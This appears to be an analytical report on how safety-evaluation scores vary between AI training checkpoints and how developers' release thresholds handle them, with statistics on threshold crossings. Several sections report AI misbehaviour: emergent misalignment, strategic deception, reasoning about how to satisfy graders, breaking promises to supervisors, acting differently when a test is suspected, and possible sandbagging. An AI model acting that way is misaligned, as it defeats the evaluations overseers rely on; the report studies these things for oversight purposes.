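If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 18% when p is 0.1% and 63% when p is 0.5%. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions on a computer screen could hijack Opus 4.8, using 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. When the model reasoned before acting, adding safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts from 7.1% to 5.1%. But the share of scenarios with at least one success rose from 50% to 57%, because the attacker went from no successes to one in one scenario. With only 14 scenarios, this share changes in steps of 7.1 points.

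### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) measured both this effect and the skill being taught at the same checkpoints. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 coding examples. They made an insecure-code version and a secure-code version of each model, with two random seeds per version. Another model rated how these versions completed 240 sentences, such as one about how to treat a person who has betrayed them, from 0 (harmful) to 10 (fully aligned). A run counted as misaligned if its ratings were significantly lower than those of the secure-code version.

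Seven runs, from five of the models, became misaligned. Training lasted about 40 steps, and the table shows the last checkpoint before each problem appeared. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness by testing whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Model | Seed | Last step before misalignment | Skill learned by then (%) | Last step before truthfulness fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93 | 12 |
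| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97 | no significant fall |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100 | no significant fall |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87 | 32 |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the skill before misalignment appeared, so stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment and kept most of the skill. The first DeepSeek-V3.1 run had 93% of the skill at step 8, when its ratings were still close to those of the secure-code version. By the end, they were 3.1 points worse on the ten-point scale. A developer tracking only the skill would have seen little change over those steps. The timing is slightly uncertain because the paper describes saving a checkpoint every five steps but lists misalignment at multiples of four.

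The earlier checkpoints may also have been less safe than they look, because a difference can be large without being statistically significant. At the end of training, one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run was 1.34 points worse than its secure-code version, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not count it as misaligned because the difference wasn't significant.

Different safety tests can give conflicting results for the same checkpoint. In the second Qwen3-235B run, misalignment appeared after step 12, but truthfulness did not decline until step 36. For 24 steps, the model would have failed one safety test and passed the other. Of the 15 runs that showed at least one of these problems, only five showed both.

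The delay between learning the skill and becoming misaligned also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the skill. No model could keep 90% of the skill without becoming misaligned. A likely reason is that bad medical advice is much closer to the test's questions about harm than insecure code is. Both experiments used deliberately bad training data, so the results show what can happen between checkpoints, but not how much safety scores usually move in ordinary training.

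The number of test questions affects how big these changes look. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. A judge model rated the harmlessness of its answers from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also scored higher on harmlessness. The largest gap in harmlessness scores was 16 to 19 points with 24 questions, depending on the question set, and 2 to 4 points with 200 to 320 questions.

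Random variation in single answers can't explain much of this, because the model answered every question 50 or 100 times. Each run probably did unusually well or badly on a few questions, and those had a large effect on the average because there were only 24 questions. The comparison was between runs, but a small set of questions would exaggerate differences between checkpoints for the same reason.

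Small tests can also hide a real trend. Runs that had learned more of the bad advice were less harmless, but noise made this hard to see with fewer questions. On one question set, the correlation between training loss and harmlessness was 0.45 with 24 questions and 0.75 with 320.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed threshold to individual checkpoints in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and tested them every 10 steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, excluding refusals and incoherent answers. Of 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, 217 were above the threshold. If all 217 came from the 24 runs that the researchers class as dangerous, those runs averaged about 9 of 13 checkpoints above it, which suggests lasting changes rather than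 brief fluctuations.

Nghiem and colleagues say that training loss mostly doesn't reflect misalignment, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a correlation between the two. They can both be right if loss tracks misalignment only when the training data are harmful. Fine-tuning on school arithmetic also lowers the loss but doesn't make the model misaligned, so a developer can't tell from a falling loss whether a model is becoming misaligned.

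### Changes between snapshots of leading models

Anthropic has also seen large changes in behaviour during post-training. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that early snapshots behaved erratically from one conversation to the next and often played characters with undesirable goals. They also obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular product. In one test, which used system prompts for tasks such as helping an app sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

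Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training. The improvement was therefore a trend with a known cause and should not count as spread between checkpoints.

Before those changes, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot. It found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying the snapshot even inside the company. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, so it is unknown how much those scores changed. Anthropic judged from similar tests of its own that the final model behaved roughly like other released models. That is plausible, because most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and Anthropic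 later reduced the model's tendency to obey such instructions.

Other safety measures hardly changed. Anthropic checked the model's written reasoning during training and found that the model knowingly made up information in less than 0.25% of cases, with similar results at earlier stages, when its behaviour was more erratic. The model's willingness to continue an escape attempt it believed it had already started also stayed largely the same, because Anthropic began to train against it only very late. The same snapshots also varied in dangerous capabilities, with some stronger in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work.

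During Claude Opus 4.8's training, the trend that most concerned Anthropic was the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, an early snapshot that was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool listed what a grader would probably check, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic saw no clear examples of this in the final model.

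Visible reasoning may show only part of the trend. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of unspoken and unprompted thoughts about graders in around 5% of sampled training episodes. The company doesn't consider the method precise, and the figure is an average over post-training, not a measurement of the final model. The model's outward behaviour was better than its predecessor's on most measures, but Anthropic acknowledges that none of the tests specifically checked whether a model behaves well only to earn reward.

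Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took four checkpoints, from early to late, of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what different authorities wanted. For example, one copy was trained on documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and a second copy was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies showed whose preference influenced the model more.

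On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed on the other two. Preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

The same method produced a much larger change when the choice was between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. This is how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise:

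| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint (%) | Late checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40 | 87 |
| Honesty | 24 | 9 |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so its standard error is less than 3 points and sampling noise can't explain the change. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the results also couldn't be explained by later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, or by the other alternatives they examined. Four checkpoints from across a whole run can show a trend, but they can't be used to estimate how much scores vary among late checkpoints. The released o3 also went through safety training, which may have changed the behaviour.

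### When a model suspects a test

A safety score can improve because the model has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it suspects are tests. If a is the share of test cases in which it suspects a test, then

measured rate = a × 2% + (1 − a) × 10%

An early checkpoint that suspects a test 20% of the time would have a measured rate of 8.4%, and a later one that suspects a test 80% of the time would have 3.6%. The score more than halves, but if the model still treats everyday use as real, users will see the same 10% rate as before.

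The score can also move the other way, depending on what the model expects the test to reward. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would look fairly safe in a test that gave that impression but dangerous in one that seemed to reward finishing the task. The early checkpoint's behaviour would depend much less on what the test seemed to reward.

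Some evidence suggests that this kind of awareness changes during training. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning about graders became more common over the same o3 run, and Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. Thinking about a grader differs slightly from suspecting a safety test, but one can lead to the other.

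Anthropic ran 200 of its audit scenarios on Opus 4.8 while suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness, to find out how much suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. Misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, increased moderately. But suppressing signals unrelated to tests also increased it, though less, and the suppression made the model's answers worse in general. Test awareness therefore probably affected the scores, but we can't reliably tell from this experiment by how much.

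The effect also depends on which test a developer uses. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the checkpoint's output included remarks that it might be in a test in 26.3% of cases. The rate was only 1.2% when the institute started the checkpoint partway through a sabotage attempt. If awareness of being tested rises during training, scores on these two tests could therefore change by different amounts even if the model's behaviour in real use stays the same.

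Capability scores could also be affected if a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic used another model to screen 780 transcripts from such tests of Opus 4.8, including a version without safety training. Researchers read the five transcripts it flagged and found no clear case of deliberate failure. Even if the screening missed nothing, the true rate could still be up to about 0.4% (3 divided by 780). Deliberate failure at that rate would lower a capability score by at most 0.4 points, although a model that hid it well could lower the score more without being flagged.

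## Which checkpoints do developers test, and how do their release policies use the scores?

Anthropic tests several checkpoints of its leading models, but most of the scores it publishes come from the final one. Its executives weigh the scores together with other evidence instead of applying a pass mark. xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closer to fixed release thresholds in 2025 by setting numerical limits on two measures. By mid-2026 its framework also relied on overall judgement. Under policies like these, a one-point difference between checkpoints is unlikely to decide a release by itself, but it is also harder for outsiders to tell what evidence would decide one.

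### From snapshots to published scores

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested several kinds of snapshot for dangerous capabilities, including snapshots with broad safety training, "helpful-only" snapshots without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the release candidate itself. It generally ran every test on every snapshot, where possible both with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

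Different snapshots were strongest in different fields, so a report on only one could have missed higher scores from another. Anthropic therefore included every snapshot's scores in the report for the chief executive, the board and the others who oversaw the decision. This is a cautious rule, because these readers can see when an earlier snapshot scored higher than the release candidate. However, the highest score depends partly on how many snapshots the company tests. The public system card gives results only for the final model unless it states otherwise.

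Anthropic described much the same process in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. It tests several snapshots, then judges risk based on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. Published results again come from final snapshots by default.

The 2026 card is inconsistent about the chemical and biological tests. In one passage, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in that chapter on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, Anthropic says several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals could otherwise have lowered them. The second account is more specific and probably correct, but it leaves out which scores came from which snapshot.

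Anthropic suspects that the earlier, helpful-only snapshot was somewhat weaker at science than the final model, with more overoptimistic plans and fewer new ideas. The snapshot also still refused a small fraction of tasks. Both problems would make the tests understate what the final model can do, and Anthropic says the first modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

xAI has published less about how it combines results. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) commits to managing risk "on various checkpoints or versions of a model", both before and after deployment. It promises a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. The framework doesn't specify whether the highest score, the latest score or some average counts when checkpoints disagree.

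### Numerical limits at xAI

The most fixed kind of threshold is a numerical limit on a named test, and few developers have relied on one. In its 2025 survey of safety policies, METR singled out the AI developers xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks.

xAI's first version was a draft with example numbers. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) suggests a limit of 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. A model as capable as those could have met the limit only if its safeguards stopped it from answering many of the questions. The number would therefore have tested the safeguards as much as the model's knowledge.

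In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a full framework with what it called quantitative thresholds. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them. A model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", the requests xAI wanted it to refuse.

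The critic calls these thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. The second limit is weak because small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they did in the 200-attempt tests of Opus 4.8. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tries 20 wordings of a question has about a 64% chance of getting at least one. The limit on MASK is looser still, since a model that lies in 49% of cases would pass.

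xAI did not apply even this limit strictly. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, it argued that the MASK results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The framework's limit had no exception for a model's intended use, as the critic points out. xAI would hardly have needed the argument if the model had passed comfortably. For restricted queries, it didn't state whether the model had met the limit.

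In December 2025, xAI (2025) still gave WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, as an example of a benchmark it would align with expert opinion. The corresponding passage in the June 2026 framework names no benchmark, and the sections on testing and accepting risk contain no numerical limits. xAI now promises to include "a margin of security" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't say how large the margin will be. It bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

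### Preset scores that prompt a closer look

Anthropic treats preset scores as less binding. For several biology tests, it defines a level of "notable capability" in advance. Reaching that level counts as evidence that a model may be dangerous, but doesn't by itself trigger safeguards or stop a release. The table shows four tests relevant to whether a model could help someone with basic technical training produce a known biological weapon.

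| Test | Preset level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a virus, long task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Obtaining a virus, long task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| VCT | at least 0.221, the average expert's score | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | all 5 criteria met for all 10 viruses | all 5 met for 1 virus |

Only the first result is close enough to its preset level for variation between checkpoints to matter much. It exceeds that level by one point, and the coding-agent tests described earlier varied by 0.7 to 1.8 points when researchers repeated them on the same model. Anthropic doesn't report how much scores on the virus task vary between checkpoints, so a neighbouring checkpoint might well have scored 0.79.

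But a score of 0.79 would have changed nothing, because Anthropic had already decided to treat earlier, less capable models as if they could help produce known weapons, and it applied the same protections to Mythos 5.1. These include classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content as they arrive. The exact score matters much less when a developer adopts safeguards before the evidence is conclusive.

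On VCT the preset level is so far below the model's score that no plausible spread could matter. A different problem shows up there. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs the test, and the update changed the scores of two older models:

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for its assessment, which is reasonable when the threshold is 0.221. But if the threshold were 0.57, Opus 5 would have scored above it and Mythos 5 below it with the old software, and the reverse with the new software. Changes of three or four points are larger than most of the late-checkpoint spreads in the earlier sections.

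Whether a model passes can also depend on whether the developer scores its average attempt or its best one. In another test, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the results for new sequences and then designs its own. Anthropic compares it with 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the field. One preset level requires the model's mean score to beat 75% of them, and a higher one requires it to beat them all. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 passed the lower level over eight attempts. One of those attempts beat the best person at prediction, so a rule based on the best attempt would have given a different result.

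None of these tests settled the more serious question of whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not, mainly because experts who worked with the model found that it seldom had original ideas and made errors that only a specialist would notice. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June 2026, but considered that judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted access to some advanced biology on both models. A graded response like this avoids choosing between full safeguards and none on the basis of one score.

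### Two uncertain results, handled differently

Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold that required its next level of protection, AI Safety Level 3. The model did better than its predecessor on tasks related to obtaining viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. Several outside testers also found its performance different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger protections as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had passed the threshold. It kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level because it concluded that this model was still below the threshold.

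Under this rule, the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold. This works like a safety margin with no set size, because the less certain the evidence is, the further below the threshold the model has to be before the developer can rule out danger.

Anthropic handled an uncertain result differently for Mythos 5.1. The test measured whether the model could run a deceptive campaign on simulated social media over several weeks, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame social divisions. Anthropic's threshold requires a model to run such operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and also to build trust with people and change their beliefs over time without their noticing. These are the median scores of the helpful-only versions over eight attempts at the hardest level, out of 32:

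| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The results for Mythos 5.1 fell within the range that Anthropic associates with the threshold, but the company classified them as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could not clearly distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. And another Claude model simulated the targets, so the results can't show whether real people would come to trust Mythos 5.1 or change their beliefs.

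The second reason is a good one, because the threshold is partly about effects on people, which the test didn't measure. The first is weaker, because a model that scores near a test's maximum may be more capable than the test can show, which is a reason for more caution. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, an inconclusive result would have meant treating the model as if it had passed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead declined to conclude that the model had passed, and meanwhile improved its safeguards and developed a better test.

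Two similarly uncertain results led to different classifications, and a reader of the policy could not have predicted the classifications from the scores alone. The practical difference may be small, because the version with full safety training refused to take part in either campaign. The danger therefore depends on whether someone can get past those refusals.

### Why Anthropic moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds

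Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0, which it said would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new rules. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together.

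Part of the reason was that thresholds had turned out to be less clear than Anthropic expected. It had hoped that capability thresholds set in advance would give the whole industry clear points at which to act together, but it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. For example, Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but could not rule it out.

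The 2026 results add two more reasons to rely on judgement. First, tests can become too easy within a year or so. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. A fixed score on those tests would still separate old models from new ones, but it would no longer indicate how dangerous a new model is. Second, tests can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because its automatic grader may reject designs that would produce a working virus and accept some that wouldn't.

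Developers can also use their judgement to be more cautious than their written policy requires. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell in advance what evidence would change the decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, describes these assessments as "a function of vibes". For example, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce certain biology reports without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had not specified how many days would count as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed it and thinks most such decisions are good. The worry is that if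 each model is only modestly better than the last, no single release may appear to cross the threshold.

Expert judgement also varies. Three chemistry specialists rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Relative to the scale, that disagreement is far larger than any late-checkpoint spread described so far. Replacing a test score with expert opinion can make an assessment more relevant, but there is no reason to expect it to be more stable.

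A company that fixes a threshold in advance limits what it can do when a result is inconvenient. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that the old policy had never been as binding as it seemed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had explicitly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

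The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The changes described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons. Nothing in these documents shows that Anthropic changed a threshold to suit a result. But calling a threshold "fixed" overstates how much it constrains the company if its wording can change between models.

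Even a poor numerical limit makes it easier to show when a developer has set aside its own rule. xAI's critic could point to the exact rule that xAI had set aside for Grok Code Fast 1. If the rule had required xAI to weigh all the evidence, xAI's explanation would have satisfied it.

### A threshold of two times the old rate

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research combines a number with a judgement. The threshold has two alternative conditions: models become able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress accelerates dramatically. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 wording of the second condition as requiring that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause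 of the acceleration. The evidence in 2026 came very close to that twofold rate.

This threshold applies to the company's whole research effort, so no single checkpoint can pass or fail it. Test scores still matter because one of the main measures is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The rate of progress is the slope of that index over time.

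*Autonomy Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the slope had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as before when Anthropic assessed the model. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains to specific advances by human researchers and argued that a fourfold increase in staff productivity was well below what would be needed to double the pace of progress.

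How much of an increase would be needed depends on the assumptions. Cotra starts from the idea that capability comes from software improvements multiplied by computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding software improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

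required increase in researchers' work = (increase in software progress)²

which gives 4 to 9 times. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as computing power, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 2, and the answer would be 2.8 to 5.2 times. A fourfold increase is at the bottom of the first range but in the middle of the second, so Anthropic's "well below" needs stronger assumptions than either of these.

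In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

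The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's own main analysis in the autumn put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Retesting would not settle whether the true figure is above or below 2, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of method.

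In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, argued from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told investors in a regulatory filing that the company had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's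 research is going. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as meeting the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's assessment of Anthropic's judgement. Anyone could at least have compared a published test score with a published limit.

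On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

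## How often would a fixed threshold be crossed by chance?

Suppose the late checkpoints of a run average 48% on a test of a dangerous capability, with a checkpoint spread of 1.8 points, and a policy requires extra safeguards for any score above 50%. A single checkpoint then has about a one in eight chance of exceeding 50%. If the developer tests ten checkpoints whose scores vary independently, there is about a three in four chance that at least one will exceed it. Whether such a crossing is an error depends on what the threshold is about.

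### Which kind of variation matters

If the policy concerns only the checkpoint that the developer releases, measurement noise is the only thing that can put its score on the wrong side of the threshold. Differences between its score and other checkpoints' scores are not measurement error. For example, a release candidate that scores 50.5% every time the developer tests it has crossed the threshold, and the lower average of its neighbours doesn't change what people can do with it.

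Checkpoint spread matters when a policy covers the whole run, or when an earlier snapshot is tested in place of the released one, as in some of Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1. The difference between the two checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.8, or 2.5 points. If the snapshot scores 48% and nothing else is known about the run, the released checkpoint has a 22% chance of scoring above 50%. This is higher than the 13% chance for a run known to average 48%, because the snapshot's score may have been unusually low.

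If a policy applies to the recipe, the spread between seeds counts as well. A seed spread of 1 point would raise the total spread to √(1.8² + 1²), or 2.1 points, and the chance of a score above 50% to 17%. After reinforcement learning, that chance could be much higher, about 35% with the 5-point spread that Verma estimates between runs of the same recipe.

### The chance that one checkpoint crosses

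If scores are normally distributed, the chance depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average from the threshold:

distance = (50 − 48) / 1.8 = 1.11 standard deviations

chance of a score above 50% = 1 − Φ(1.11) = 0.13

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

Manufacturers face the same problem. They often approve a production process if an index of its precision, estimated from 20 to 50 parts, reaches 1.33. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that a process whose true index is exactly 1.33 passes about half the time, however many parts the manufacturer measures. Measuring more parts only narrows the range around 1.33 in which decisions are unreliable. With 30 parts, the paper's formula gives a process with a true index of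 1.2 about a 22% chance of passing.

The same applies to a model that scores very close to the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one of Anthropic's tests, which had a threshold of 0.6. If scores on that test had a spread of 1.8 points, another late checkpoint would have had about a 44% chance of scoring below the threshold.

The chance of scoring on the wrong side of the threshold falls quickly as a run's average moves away from it. This table uses the 1.8-point spread and applies to averages above and below the threshold, so a run that averages 52% has the same chance of scoring below 50% as a run that averages 48% has of scoring above it.

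| Distance of the average from the threshold (points) | One checkpoint on the wrong side | At least one of ten independent checkpoints on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

A single score has more than a 5% chance of falling on the wrong side of the threshold when the run's average is within about 3 points of it (1.645 times the spread of 1.8 points). So one score can't reliably classify a run that averages between 47% and 53%. The width of this band is proportional to the spread. Heineman and colleagues measured spreads of 0.2 to 2 points in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The band would extend 0.3 points either side of the threshold for the smallest of those spreads and 3.3 points for the largest.

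The 5% is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the acceptable risk from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. In the example, with no other information about the run, the score would have to be at least 4.2 points below the threshold.

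The 1.8-point spread is itself an estimate. If it came from ten checkpoints, the true spread could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.3 points, and the chance that one checkpoint scores above 50% could be from 5% to 27%. That chance also depends on whether scores are trending. If they rise by 0.3 points per checkpoint, the average reaches 50% within seven checkpoints, and after that a score above the threshold would no longer be due to chance.

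### The highest of ten

Each checkpoint in the example has a probability of 0.867 of staying below the threshold. If the ten scores vary independently,

chance that at least one is above 50% = 1 − 0.867¹⁰ = 0.76

The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 48% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the highest score averages 48 + 1.54 × 1.8, or 50.8%. A developer who reports the highest score will therefore usually report one above the 50% threshold, even though the run's average is two points below it.

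Taking the highest of ten scores in effect lowers the threshold. The highest score has an even chance of exceeding 50% when the run averages only 47.3%. The range of averages where the decision is uncertain moves down from 47–53% to about 45.4–48.8%. It narrows because the highest of ten scores varies less than a single score.

Public rankings of chatbots have the same problem when developers privately test several versions and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal model. The effect depends on how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, a 50-point rise implies a standard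 deviation of about 27 points.

### When checkpoints are correlated

When the scores of late checkpoints are correlated, testing ten checkpoints gives fewer than ten independent chances to cross the threshold. If all ten always had the same score, testing ten would give the same chance of crossing it as testing one.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a formula for the cases in between. Applied to checkpoints, it divides each score's distance from the average into a part that all ten share and a part that belongs to that checkpoint alone. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, then

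chance that at least one crosses = average over G of [1 − Φ((1.11 − √ρ × G) / √(1 − ρ))¹⁰]

where G is the shared part, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any given value of G, the ten remaining parts are independent, so the tenth power is the chance that none of the scores crosses. The average highest score is 48 + 1.54 × 1.8 × √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between any two scores | Chance that at least one of ten is above 50% | Average highest score (%) |
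|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 50.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 50.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 48.0 |

Yang and Chen apply the formula to 27 versions of a model, the number of Llama 4 variants Meta tested privately before one release. The 27 versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation they assumed.

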